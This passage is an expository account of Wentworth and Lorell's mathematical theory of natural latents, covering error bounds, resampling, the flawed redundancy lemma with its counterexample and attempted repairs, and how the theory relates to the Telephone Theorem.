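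The same argument works with errors. Suppose that, given Bob's latent, Alice's uncertainty about her own latent Λ is at most δ bits for every mediator Bob could use. Then H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both at most δ, since X₁ and X₂ are among his choices. Conversely, if Alice's latent is natural with redundancy error ε and Bob's mediates exactly, the uncertainty is at most 2ε. The redundancy error therefore gives the worst-case uncertainty to within a factor of two. For the bent coin and its two flips, this means no guarantee can be better than 0.47 bits.

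An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, was about when Alice's latent "can be faithfully expressed" in terms of Bob's. It used stochastic latents and guaranteed that Alice's latent gives Bob no information about the observables beyond what his own gives him. Alice's latent could therefore contain lottery numbers that Bob doesn't know, and he could match her predictions without knowing her latent's value. Wentworth and Lorell later called that version mediocre, mainly for this reason.

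If the guarantee holds, two people who use words for natural latents could be sure that a translation exists. They would still have to work out which word refers to which latent, and over which parts of the world. The theorem also gives an error bound for the result about future scientific theories in *A Correspondence Theorem*, which had only assumed that the result extends to measurements that agree approximately.

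The theorem has error terms for imperfect mediation and imperfect redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Real people, and theories before and after a scientific revolution, agree only roughly. Alice and Bob must also share the division into X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about things outside the pair.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

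In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (heads or tails, whichever came up more), and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She starts out treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The two batches are the chunks, and the coin's bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is the redundant latent, since Carol can read it exactly from the first batch and guess it from the second. A coin that favoured heads in one batch probably favoured heads in the other.

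Wentworth and Lorell sum over all possible pairs of counts and find that 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median remain after seeing the second batch. A rough estimate explains this figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That has a prior probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

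With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, so a guess of the median from the bias is wrong at most 6 per cent of the time. Because the first batch determines the median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The paper leaves this refinement as an exercise. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits, and the guess is wrong a little over 1 per cent of the time. The theorem's original bound is about three times the calculated value, but it can be applied without considering the bias and the median together.

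The example works even though the median is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them, so given the median they still share about 2.9 bits. Someone who knows only that the coin favours heads can predict the second batch much better after seeing the first, for instance by learning that the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and not 60.

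The unrounded bias is not a precise natural latent either. Someone who has seen one batch learns about half a bit more about the bias from the other, so the strong redundancy error is about half a bit. Rounding the bias more coarsely reduces the redundancy error but increases the mediation error, and the median is an extreme case of rounding. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* overlooks this tradeoff. It describes a coin with its bias printed on a label and two sets of 200 tosses, and proposes the first binary digit of the label as a deterministic natural latent. Either set of tosses reveals this digit with high confidence. But if every bias is equally likely, the two sets share about 2.7 bits of information, and one binary digit can account for at most one bit.

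### A hidden bit and groups of sensors

A latent with only two values behaves much better. In the earlier example, sensors that each err one time in ten read a hidden fair bit. Suppose every chunk contains m of these sensors. The readings are independent given the bit, so mediation holds exactly, and the only error is the uncertainty about the bit that remains after seeing one chunk.

For m = 1 this is the bent coin again, with 0.47 bits. For m = 3, the three sensors agree with one another 73 per cent of the time, and the bit is then almost certain, with only 0.015 bits of uncertainty. In the other 27 per cent of cases they split two to one. The odd sensor cancels one of the others, which leaves as much uncertainty as a single reading, 0.47 bits. The average is

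0.73 × 0.015 + 0.27 × 0.469 ≈ 0.14 bits.

Suppose someone else has a different latent for the same readings, and we know only that two of the chunks are independent given that latent. By the theorem, that person's uncertainty about the bit is at most twice the redundancy error.

| Sensors per chunk | Redundancy error (bits) | Bound for any other mediator (bits) | Wrong guesses of the bit, at most |
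|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.94 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.28 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 4.3% |
| 9 | 0.0046 | 0.0092 | 0.5% |

With one sensor per chunk the bound is nearly the full bit, so the theorem is true but useless. With nine the bound is small, even though the system has only eighteen sensors. The theorem applies directly to finite systems, whereas the Telephone Theorem and repeated resampling require the number of sensors, chunks or steps to go to infinity. The bound in bits is at most twice as large as it needs to be, because the other person might be using the readings of one chunk as the latent, and that person's uncertainty about the bit is exactly the redundancy error. The bound in the last column is looser, since the same person would guess the bit wrongly only 10 per cent of the time with one sensor per chunk and about 0.09 per cent of the time with nine.

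### Errors that grow with the number of chunks

Under weak redundancy the corresponding bound depends on n, the number of chunks. Assume that Λ mediates exactly, that Λ′ satisfies I(Λ′;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, and that the chunks account for everything the two latents have in common. How much could Λ′ reveal about the chunks to someone who already knows Λ? Reveal the chunks one at a time and add up what each shares with Λ′. Given Λ, the chunks are independent, so a person who also knew all the other chunks would find at least as much in common between Λ′ and Xᵢ as a person who knew only the earlier ones. By weak redundancy that amount is at most ε. There are n chunks, so

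I(Λ′; X | Λ) ≤ nε.

If the mediator is imperfect as well, its error can count up to n − 1 times.

A better proof could not remove the factor n. Suppose the chunks are 1,000 independent fair coin flips, and Λ′ is a noisy record of them in which each entry is right 55 per cent of the time. Given the other 999 flips, each flip shares only 0.007 bits with the record, so the record satisfies weak redundancy to within 0.007 bits. Yet it contains 7.2 bits about the flips as a whole. None of this information is common to different flips, since they are already independent given an empty latent. Weak redundancy limits the information lost by leaving out one chunk, but these small losses can add up over many chunks.

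Strong redundancy excludes the record, because one flip reveals almost none of the 7.2 bits. With strong redundancy, the argument needs only two chunks, and the bound is ε_med + 2ε however many chunks there are. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* points out that comparing two people's latents doesn't require strong redundancy over every chunk, and that two or three chunks are enough.

The usual remedy is to regroup, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two chunks, the first 500 and the last 500, instead of 1,000 chunks. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to give much better bounds. For the hidden bit, larger groups do reduce each chunk's error, as the table shows. For the coin of unknown bias, regrouping does not improve the bound. With 1,000 separate flips, the weak error is about 0.0007 bits, which gives 0.7 bits when multiplied by 1,000. With two batches of 500, the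 strong error is half a bit, which the theorem counts twice, so the bound is one bit. More flips would not change this, because a second batch of the same size always halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. For a six-sided die, which has five independent probabilities, the second batch adds about two and a half bits.

Regrouping does help in another way, by making the result apply to more latents. To mediate between 1,000 separate flips, another person's latent has to make every flip independent of the others. To mediate between the two batches, it only has to make one batch independent of the other, and the flips within each batch can remain dependent.

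### When the errors are exactly zero

If all the errors are zero, redundancy means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, which is a deterministic constraint between the chunks. Mediation means that the chunks are independent given Λ, the value of this constraint. Conversely, if the chunks are independent given the value of some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), that value is a natural latent, since it mediates by assumption and we can compute it from either chunk. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the chunks are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. *A Correspondence Theorem* had found the same condition for minimal latents of two variables. The result also holds for more than two chunks, with one function for each.

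We can see the condition in a table of joint probabilities with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. An exact natural latent exists when we can reorder the rows and columns so that all the non-zero entries fall into separate blocks, no row or column passes through two blocks, and the two variables are independent within each block. The latent is the label of the block. For the two cards, the table has 52 rows and 52 columns, and sorting by suit gives four 13-by-13 blocks in which every entry is 1/676.

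Without those zeros, every combination of values is possible, so the whole table is one block, the only constraint is a constant, and an exact natural latent exists only if the chunks are independent. The sensors' table has no zeros, because all the sensors in a chunk could err at once, however many there are. But with nine sensors per chunk, the majorities in the two chunks disagree only about 0.18 per cent of the time. Nearly all the probability therefore lies in two blocks, and the error of 0.0046 bits measures the effect of the small remainder.

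The two counts of heads in Carol's batches instead give a blurred band along the diagonal of the table. We can cut the band into blocks, but wherever we cut, some of the probability falls outside the blocks. With few cuts, each block contains a long stretch of the band, so the counts remain dependent within it. With many cuts, more of the probability lies near a cut, so one batch often leaves us unsure of the block. The temperature of a gas also varies continuously, so estimates of it from two chunks of the gas give a similar band. That band is much narrower, because a chunk large enough to see contains an enormous number of molecules.

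## Resampling once instead of forever

Mediation and redundancy let us check a proposed latent, but they don't help us find one. A die's bias is an obvious candidate, but an unfamiliar distribution may have none. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) gave a method that needs no candidate, which was to redraw the chunks forever and see what information survives. But the result depended on how many rounds counted as forever. In December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell returned to the method and redrew the chunks only once.

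For each chunk, draw a new value from its distribution given the *old* values of all the other chunks. The redraws happen simultaneously, so no new value influences another. Call the whole collection of new values X′:

P[X′ = x′ | X = x] = P[X₁ = x′₁ | X₋₁ = x₋₁] · ... · P[Xₙ = x′ₙ | X₋ₙ = x₋ₙ].

This formula gives the probability of X′ given the chunks, so X′ is itself a latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if any approximate natural latent exists, X′ is one too.

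Suppose the chunks are three batches of 500 rolls of a biased die. We get X′₁ by drawing a bias from the posterior given the 1,000 rolls in the other two batches, then simulating 500 rolls of a die with that bias. We get X′₂ and X′₃ the same way, drawing a new bias each time. The new rolls resemble the old ones only in the bias behind them. In general, if each chunk consists of the value of a natural latent plus its own noise, redrawing keeps the value and replaces the noise. X′ is as large as the system, but nearly everything in it is irrelevant to the original chunks.

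### The proof for three chunks

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved the conjecture for strong redundancy. Their proof starts with a latent Λ over three chunks that has mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy error ε_red. It relies on the fact that any two old chunks, together with the new value of the third, have exactly the same joint distribution as the three old chunks.

It starts by showing that any one chunk makes the other two nearly independent. What X₁ and X₂ share given X₃ must either go through Λ or bypass it, so

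I(X₁; X₂ | X₃) ≤ I(X₁; Λ | X₃) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ, X₃) ≤ ε_red + ε_med.

We can replace X₁ with X′₁ on the left without changing the value, because the joint distribution is the same.

Once we know X₁ and X₃, X₂ gives no further information about X′₂, which we drew using only X₁ and X₃. By the previous step, it gives at most ε_med + ε_red of further information about each of X′₁ and X′₃. So X′ is weakly redundant, with an error of at most 2(ε_med + ε_red).

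A redundant latent can't contain much about the chunks that a mediator lacks. Applying this to X′ and Λ costs the weak redundancy error plus one mediation error for each chunk. The three chunks together give

I(X′; X | Λ) ≤ 3 · (2(ε_med + ε_red) + ε_med) = 9ε_med + 6ε_red.

A single chunk already provides nearly everything the chunks reveal about Λ, with a loss of at most ε_red. Adding this loss gives the bound for strong redundancy:

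I(X′; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ) ≤ 9ε_med + 7ε_red.

Mediation then follows without further assumptions. X′₁ is exactly as useful as X₁ for predicting X₂ and X₃, so all of X′ gives at least as much information about them as X₁ does. By strong redundancy, X₁ and X′ together give only slightly more information about them than X₁ alone. So once we know X′, learning X₁ adds at most the redundancy error to our information about X₂ and X₃.

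The result is useful even when X′ has a large error, because every latent then has a fairly large error and we can stop looking for a good one. Wentworth and Lorell computed X′ for their 24 instruments that measure one normally distributed quantity, without using the quantity itself.

| Error in bits | The measured quantity | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
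| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

X′ does about as well as the quantity that generated the data. From the strong redundancy error, they concluded that 9ε_med + 7ε_red is at least 2.13 bits for every latent in this system, which still allows a latent with an error of 0.13 bits on each condition. The first step of their proof rules out much more. If we set aside one instrument and split the rest into groups of 12 and 11, the two groups still share 1.21 bits given that instrument's reading, so ε_med + ε_red is at least 1.21 bits for any latent.

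The same step suggests a test for real data. If three variables have a good natural latent, any two of them are nearly independent given the third. Conversely, if any two are nearly independent given the third, each variable is a natural latent over the other two. A researcher can therefore search a dataset for such triples without first guessing the latent.

The proof does not work for two chunks because it needs a third chunk to make the first two independent. Wentworth and Lorell expected that a proof for two chunks exists and would improve the factors of 9 and 7. They left the conjecture open under weak redundancy and have since focused on the strong condition.

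Many everyday concepts fall between strong and weak redundancy. No single atom of a dog is enough to recognise it, so strong redundancy fails if the chunks are atoms. Weak redundancy requires only that we can recognise the dog after losing one atom, when in fact we could lose most of them. Requiring that any 2 per cent of the atoms be enough would also admit a message encoded so that any 2 per cent of the chunks reveal it completely and any smaller set reveals nothing, which doesn't resemble an everyday concept like a dog. Grouping the atoms into a few large chunks avoids the problem when there is a sensible way to group them.

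### Why the draw has to be noisy

Summarising the rolls of a die by their observed frequencies would avoid the random draws in X′, but the exact frequencies fail both conditions when the chunks are single rolls. If we know how many times each face came up in 1,000 rolls, we can count the faces in any 999 of them and work out the last one with certainty, which violates mediation. The last roll therefore also adds a great deal to what the others reveal about the frequencies, which violates even weak redundancy.

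A bias drawn from the posterior given the same rolls works well because it has the same joint distribution with the rolls as the true bias. The rolls are therefore exactly independent given the drawn bias. We can compare the two summaries after 1,000 flips of a coin that is equally likely to have any bias.

| Error in bits | Exact frequency of heads | Bias drawn from the posterior |
|---|---|---|
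| Mediation, all flips together | about 4.9 | 0 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.72 | 0.0007 |

If the coin is roughly fair, the drawn bias typically differs from the observed frequency by 1.6 percentage points, or 16 heads. This difference is too small to matter for predicting new flips, but it hides the contribution of any one old flip. The harmful information was all in the last digits of the frequency, because a frequency of 0.537 gives the exact count of 537 heads. That count can only be estimated from a drawn bias of 0.537.

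In the tree of copied strings, by contrast, the information that reached distant layers was in an average. The exact average of a finite layer has the same defect as the exact frequencies, because anyone who knows it and all the strings but one can calculate the length of the last. But in the tree, only the limit of the averages over ever larger layers mattered, and no single string affects that limit. In a finite system, we have to blur the average so that no one can calculate the last string's length exactly.

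We can also round instead of adding noise. Suppose we report the number of heads in 1,000 flips, rounded down to the nearest hundred. Then any 999 of the flips determine the report unless their count is one below a multiple of 100, and the average uncertainty is about 0.007 bits. This is ten times the error of the noisy bias, and the flips are no longer exactly independent given the report. In return, the latent is a function of the data and satisfies a form of redundancy based on conditional entropy, like the one in the 2025 paper.

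### The attempt to remove the noise

Wentworth and Lorell conjecture that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one, which would mean that rounding can always replace noise with modest loss. They say they used stochastic latents in their first paper, despite the weaker guarantees, because they worried about losing generality. If the conjecture is true, the deterministic definition loses little generality.

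They offered a bounty for a proof, and after four months of work they published their own in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The stated result was that if two chunks have a stochastic latent with all errors at most ε, they also have a deterministic latent with errors of at most 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell began the proof by replacing Λ with a new latent Λ′, drawn from P[Λ | X₂]. This makes one of the two redundancy conditions exact, because Λ′ depends on the chunks only through X₂. They then considered the latents that keep this condition exact and for which none of the other errors can be reduced without increasing another. They showed that if two values of such a latent can both occur with the same value of X₂, both values lead to the same predictions about X₁. Merging the two values therefore doesn't increase any error. After all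 such mergers, each value of X₂ belongs to exactly one value of the latent, so the latent is a deterministic function of X₂.

The argument needs the first replacement to be harmless. Wentworth and Lorell had a separate lemma for this, published as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. If both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, the lemma claimed that

I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁) ≤ 9ε.

Its proof had three steps. To make all the errors as small as we like, replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a small probability p and is otherwise a constant, which multiplies every error by p. It is then enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors. For tiny errors, replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is

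2 Σ (√P[x] − √Q[x])²

when we measure information in natural units. This is an ordinary squared distance, so we can use ordinary geometry. Getting from P[Λ | X₂] to P[Λ′ | X₁] takes three moves, each with a length of at most √(ε/2). The whole distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

### The step that failed

In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who were studying the proof in a project at the research group Dovetail, found that the second step was wrong. Their objection and the replies to it appear in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The Hellinger approximation requires the ratio Q/P to be close to 1 for every outcome. Mixing in a constant makes the divergence small without bringing the ratios any closer to 1, because it shrinks both probabilities by the same factor. If P gives a rare outcome a probability of 100z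 and Q gives it z, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation, however small z is. This factor grows without limit as P/Q increases.

An example with two smoke detectors shows that the lemma is false, not just its proof. Each day, both detectors sound with probability z, the hall detector sounds alone with probability z, and otherwise neither sounds. Let X₁ and X₂ be whether the kitchen and hall detectors sound, and let Λ = X₁, so that X₁ determines Λ exactly. X₂ leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ when the hall detector sounds, which happens with probability 2z, so the only error is 2z bits.

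If we instead draw Λ′ using the hall detector alone, Λ′ is "no" when that detector is silent and a fair coin toss when it sounds. Λ′ is therefore "yes" on half the days when only the hall detector sounds. Someone who knows only that the kitchen detector is silent gives "yes" a probability of about z/2, while someone who also knows that the hall detector sounded gives it a probability of one half. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which on these days is log₂(1/z) bits, or about 40 bits if z is one in a trillion. The new error is about (z/2)(log₂(1/z) + 0.44), compared with the old error of 2z.

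| Probability z | New error divided by old error |
|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 1.8 |
| One in a million | 5.1 |
| One in a trillion | 10.1 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 20 |

No constant factor is large enough. The lemma's assumption that every combination has positive probability doesn't help, since we could give the missing combinations a far smaller probability. Here we could have avoided the problem by drawing Λ′ from the kitchen detector. But if the house has a second, independent pair of detectors with the roles reversed, and the latent records one detector from each pair, the same problem arises whichever side we draw from.

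Before publication, Wentworth and Lorell had searched numerically for the worst case and found a new error of about four times the sum of the two old ones. When they also counted the mediation error of Λ, the ratio was only about one. Such a search can mislead because, as the detectors show, the ratio gets large only when nearly all the probability is on one outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had come across examples like this and taken them for numerical errors. Gillen also spent a day looking for the cause of the violation in his own code before he reconsidered. He and Harwood then confirmed it in SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, with a ratio above 10, and later found cases where the ratio goes to infinity.

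### Attempts at a rescue

The authors accepted the counterexample within days. In one update, they gave a probability above 80 per cent that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". The damage was narrower, because neither the 2024 theorem about X′ nor the proof that a mediator determines every redundant latent uses the lemma.

They did recover a weaker result. Let Q be the distribution in which we redraw Λ from X₁, S the one in which we redraw it from X₂, and R the one in which we do both in turn. Then

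D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

This bounds the average error under the original distribution P, but the lemma needs the average under the redrawn one. With the smoke detectors, the case that would add a large error, a "yes" on a day when the kitchen detector is silent, never happens under P. A similar claim about arbitrary diagrams turned out to be false.

Lorell found another workaround at the end of October by measuring errors with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average. An outcome to which one distribution gives almost no probability can add at most one bit to this divergence. Each error of the redrawn latent is then at most five times the sum of the original errors. But the other theorems about natural latents use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Lorell was unsure whether to switch them all to the new measure.

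Gillen and Harwood kept the original measure and looked for evidence about the conjecture itself. Two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂). A copy of one chunk has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is what the other chunk leaves uncertain about it. So, as Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, notes, there is always a deterministic latent with an error of at most

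min[ I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁) ].

The constant works well when the chunks are nearly independent, and the copy when they are nearly identical. Noise helps most between these extremes. Suppose two fair bits differ 11 per cent of the time. They share half a bit of information, and knowing one leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the other, so the constant and the copy both have a total error of 0.50 bits. No other function of the two bits does better. A noisy latent that is a fair coin toss when the bits differ, and reports their common value 95 per cent of the time when they agree, has a mediation error of 0.07 bits and two redundancy errors of 0.10 bits each, for a total of 0.27. Noise therefore reduces the error by a factor of 1.8. Gillen and Harwood found no larger factor in extensive searches over pairs of variables with two or three values each.

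Harwood suggested proving the conjecture by showing that a stochastic latent can't do much better than this minimum. That can't work for larger systems. Suppose each chunk is a string of 2,000 fair bits. The first 1,000 are the same in both chunks, and the rest are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, yet all three quantities in the minimum are 1,000 bits. A general proof needs latents like the shared half, which is neither a constant nor a copy of either chunk.

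Wentworth and Lorell published a new proof on 11 August 2026. They could not repair the old step, according to a notice on their 2025 post that now links to the new proof. As of October 2026, the conjecture has a proof again, but nobody found the error in the first one for nearly two months, so the new one deserves the same scrutiny from outsiders.

The new result compares latents by the sum of their three errors, and some way of combining the errors is necessary. One latent for the two bits that differ 11 per cent of the time copies the first bit with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.495 bits, slightly below the constant latent's 0.50, and its redundancy error is 0.005 bits. Any function of the two bits that matches it on mediation has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, a hundred times as much. Making the copy rarer increases this factor without limit,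 while the total errors of the noisy latent and the constant remain almost equal.

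## Where the two definitions agree, and what the later one drops

When a steel shaft turns in its bearings, someone at one end who wants to predict the atoms at the other end needs only the speed of rotation, so the speed is the information that matters at a distance. The speed is also a natural latent over the two ends, because anyone can measure it at either end, and once we know it, the atoms' vibrations at one end don't help us predict those at the other. The 2020 and 2025 definitions therefore agree about the shaft, and working from one to the other shows why.

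### From distance to chunks and back

Suppose the shaft is infinitely long and we cut it into thin slices B₁, B₂, B₃, and so on. Each slice has finitely many possible states and is a Markov blanket between the slices before it and those after it. Let T be everything we could still work out about the shaft no matter which finite set of slices we threw away. T is then the information that reaches every distance. Suppose also that T amounts to a finite number of bits.

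For redundancy, a single slice must reveal T. The whole shaft determines T, so the uncertainty about T given the first m slices approaches zero as m grows. The later slices alone also determine T, and they depend on the earlier ones only through Bₘ. So Bₘ gives as much information about T as the first m slices together, and H(T | Bₘ) → 0.

For mediation, we need distant slices to share nothing else. Because the slices form a chain, I(Bₘ; Bₙ) is all the information that Bₘ shares with the shaft from the nth slice on. By the Telephone Theorem it falls towards a limit as n grows, and this limit is what Bₘ shares with T. Hence

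I(Bₘ; Bₙ | T) = I(Bₘ; Bₙ) − I(Bₘ; T) → 0.

T is a natural latent over two slices, with errors as small as we like, if the first slice is far enough along and the second is much farther along. The same holds for three or more slices, because the mediation errors between successive slices just add.

The argument uses locality, since otherwise the slices wouldn't form a chain. It also requires each chunk to contain a whole slice, because a smaller piece may not carry the surviving information. If T is a continuous quantity, such as an exact speed, we have to round it first. The shaft also has only one direction, whereas a block of metal has many.

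Going from redundancy back to distance is easier and needs no limit. Suppose we can read some latent Λ from each of two chunks, with an error of at most ε bits each. Take any set of variables B that separates the chunks. The chunks are exactly independent given B, so B is a mediator, and a mediator determines everything redundant. With no mediation error, the bound is

H(Λ | B) ≤ 2ε.

So whatever we can read at both ends of the shaft, we can also read from every slice in between. This is a finite version of the idea behind the Telephone Theorem.

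### How much of the general claim anyone has proved

In December 2022 Wentworth made the much broader claim that, in infinite systems where each variable interacts directly with a bounded number of neighbours, information at a distance, highly redundant information and minimal latents all give the same summary. He counted this convergence among his main pieces of mathematical evidence. Some parts of the claim are much better supported than others.

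| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Along a chain of layers, beliefs about the first layer approach a limit | Proved by Lang, Chan and Jenner |
| Whatever survives distance also survives resampling | Short proof for exact constraints, sketch for limits |
| Distant parts are independent given what resampling conserves | Unproved, since the argument relied on the false theorem about locality |
| For finitely many states, every latent that makes the chunks independent contains what resampling conserves | Proved |
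| Every infinite system with boundedly many neighbours has a minimal latent, in the weakened sense | Sketch that relies on the unproved independence |
| Redundancy and minimal latents agree even without locality | Conjecture, without a sketch |

Information repeated in enough places must be present over long distances, because only a limited number of atoms lie near any one atom. In a cubic lattice, where each atom has six neighbours, only 1,561 atoms lie within ten steps of a given atom, including the atom itself. If 1,562 atoms all carry the same fact, two of them must be more than ten steps apart, and every wall of atoms separating those two must carry it as well. If infinitely many atoms carry the fact, it must be carried over arbitrarily large distances.

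Minimal latents are better evidence than the agreement between distance and resampling. Wentworth designed resampling to capture what the Telephone Theorem needed, whereas minimal latents came from asking what a learner's concept should contain. But for infinite systems, much of the agreement is expected but unproven until someone proves the missing independence result.

### A fact that only two trees share

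Suppose two trees in a wood of a hundred are grafts from the same parent and share 50 bits of detail that no other tree has. Under the strict version of the 2022 condition, a minimal latent for the wood has to include these 50 bits, because the two grafts aren't independent without them and the bits can still be recovered after any one tree is removed.

Under the 2025 definition, the wood has no good natural latent at all. Any third tree is independent of the shared detail. If we can read Λ from that tree to within ε_red, then Λ contains at most ε_red bits about the detail, and the two grafts still share at least 50 − ε_red bits given Λ. So

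ε_med + ε_red ≥ 50,

whatever latent we try. Removing one of the grafts solves the problem, and so does treating the pair as a single chunk.

Under the 2020 definition, the answer depends on how far apart the grafts are. The summary of either graft can omit the detail if they grow side by side, because each counts as nearby for the other, but must include it if they grow on different continents. The detail must also have reached both places somehow, here through the cuttings and the parent tree. Wentworth allowed for this in 2022, noting that a single tree may be highly redundant if we use a separate variable for its state at each time.

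### A secret that only whole layers reveal

Now suppose every layer of a chain contains two variables. One is a fresh random key bit K. The other is the exclusive-or of K with a secret bit S, so it equals S when K is 0 and the opposite of S when K is 1. The pair reveals S, but either variable alone is a fair coin toss whatever S is. At each layer, S is decoded from the layer before and encrypted with a new key, so the system is local and S can be recovered at any distance.

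If the chunks are layers, S is both an exact natural latent and the information relevant far away. If the chunks are single variables, no single variable determines S, and the redundancy error is a full bit. The 2020 definition has the same problem, because a single variable gives no information about distant layers and so its summary is empty. Resampling one variable at a time instead conserves too much. It keeps every key along with S, because each key can be restored from its partner and the secret.

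We could also put all the keys into one chunk and all the encrypted bits into the other. With ten layers, there is again an exact natural latent, which records whether each key matches the next one. We can read these nine bits from either chunk, because the secret cancels when we compare two encrypted bits. Given the nine bits, each chunk has one bit left, and those two bits are independent. This latent contains nothing about S, so the same system has a one-bit natural latent and a nine-bit one with no information in common, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either. Wentworth would reject the second division because a chunk that takes half of every layer from one end to the other isn't a region of space. That is a good reason, but it is based on physics rather than on mediation or redundancy.

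### Ripples between neighbouring layers

Suppose instead that each layer passes on one bit, S, perfectly and a second bit, the ripple, with a one-in-ten chance of flipping it. Only S satisfies the Telephone Theorem's constraint. Adjacent layers also share 0.53 bits through the ripple, so they aren't independent given S. Adding the ripple to the latent removes this mediation error but introduces a redundancy error of 0.47 bits.

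The mediation error of S across a hundred successive layers adds up to about 53 bits. If we keep only every tenth layer, the error is about 0.07 bits, so we have to discard nine tenths of the system to get a good natural latent over the rest.

If a ripple passed exactly from one layer to the next and then vanished, the two adjacent layers that shared it would have an exact natural latent made up of S and the ripple, even though the ripple has no relevance at long distance.

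### Two oaks and a pine

Suppose all trees share 1,000 bits of general facts, each species adds 100 bits of its own, and the rest of each tree is independent detail. Wentworth wanted the concept of a tree to contain only the general facts.

The 2025 definition gives different results for different chunks. For one oak, one pine and one beech, the natural latent is the 1,000 bits of general facts, with no error. For two oaks and a pine, the facts about oaks have the same effect as the detail that the grafted trees shared, so every latent has a total error of at least 100 bits. For three woods that each contain oaks, pines and beeches, there is again an exact natural latent, of 1,300 bits, because we can learn the facts about every species from each wood.

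One reader of the 2023 framework objected that, with this last kind of latent, the concept "human" would have to contain the facts about every subgroup of humans, which seemed very ugly and not what we want the concept to do. The objection is fair if the chunks are large mixed samples. If each chunk were one person from a different subgroup, the latent would contain only what the subgroups share, but we would already need to know the subgroups to choose such chunks.

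### Distance returns with the chunks

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture their observables as separated in space or time, but their theorems do not require it. This helps with concepts whose instances are scattered, such as pencils, because we can't nest Markov blankets around the concept of a pencil. They treat the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs, wherever the dogs live. In 2022, Wentworth already expected redundancy to be useful in nonlocal models, particularly for recognising pencils as a kind of object.

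For physical systems, the choice of chunks still depends on distance. When Wentworth and Lorell apply their definition to a gas, they require chunks that are "not too close together spatially", since otherwise the chunks would not be independent given the temperature. Their example of *timescale separation* uses distance in time instead. If, after some number of steps, one component of a system has almost certainly stayed the same while the rest has become nearly random, that component is an approximate natural latent between the initial and final states.

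One example uses the slow bit that flips one time in a million and the fast bit that flips one time in ten. The chunks are the starting layer and a layer some number of steps later, each containing both bits. The latent is the starting value of the slow bit, and the errors are measured in bits.

| Steps between the chunks | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.00002 |
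| 10 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000 | 0.987 |

The total error is smallest at around twenty steps and stays near or below a hundredth of a bit from ten steps to a thousand. Lang, Chan and Jenner suggested looking for this kind of plateau. We can recognise it with the 2025 definition, although we have to try different distances ourselves.

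### Why there should be redundancy at all

The Telephone Theorem explained redundancy by the layers that information must pass through to reach a distant place. In the later theory, redundancy is a condition that a latent may or may not satisfy. Alice has a reason to want a redundant latent, but this doesn't make information in the world redundant.

The old explanation is still usable alongside the new definition, and it also applies beyond the shaft example. Two dogs on different continents resemble each other because each inherited its features from common ancestors through an unbroken line of animals. Two pencils resemble each other because factories copy a design. If we include time among the directions in which information can travel, these are local processes, and the bound H(Λ | B) ≤ 2ε applies to any set of variables that separates one dog's history from the other's. The bound doesn't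 predict which features the copying will preserve, which for dogs depends on biology.

### Keeping the details local

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth stated a theorem that a system's details stay local once we know what resampling conserves. The theorem was false, and nothing in the 2025 definition directly replaces it, because mediation concerns only the chunks we have chosen.

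A weaker result still holds, however. Let B be a Markov blanket between two sides of a system, L and R. If we also know a latent Λ, the two sides may become dependent, but only by a limited amount:

I(L; R | B, Λ) ≤ I(L; R, Λ | B) = I(L; Λ | B, R) ≤ H(Λ | B).

If we can read Λ from the blanket, then learning Λ tells us nothing new once we have seen the blanket, so the blanket still separates the two sides. If the blanket lies between two chunks from which we can read Λ, the dependence is at most 2ε.

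When the first and fourth people in the ring of six both wore red hats, their hats left a full bit of uncertainty about whether the arrangement was frozen. Learning whether it was frozen could therefore make the hats on either side depend on each other. In the shaft, any complete slice reveals the speed, so learning the speed doesn't make the parts on either side depend on each other. The half-dozen atoms around a single atom reveal very little about the speed, so the bound gives no guarantee at that scale.

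### Existence

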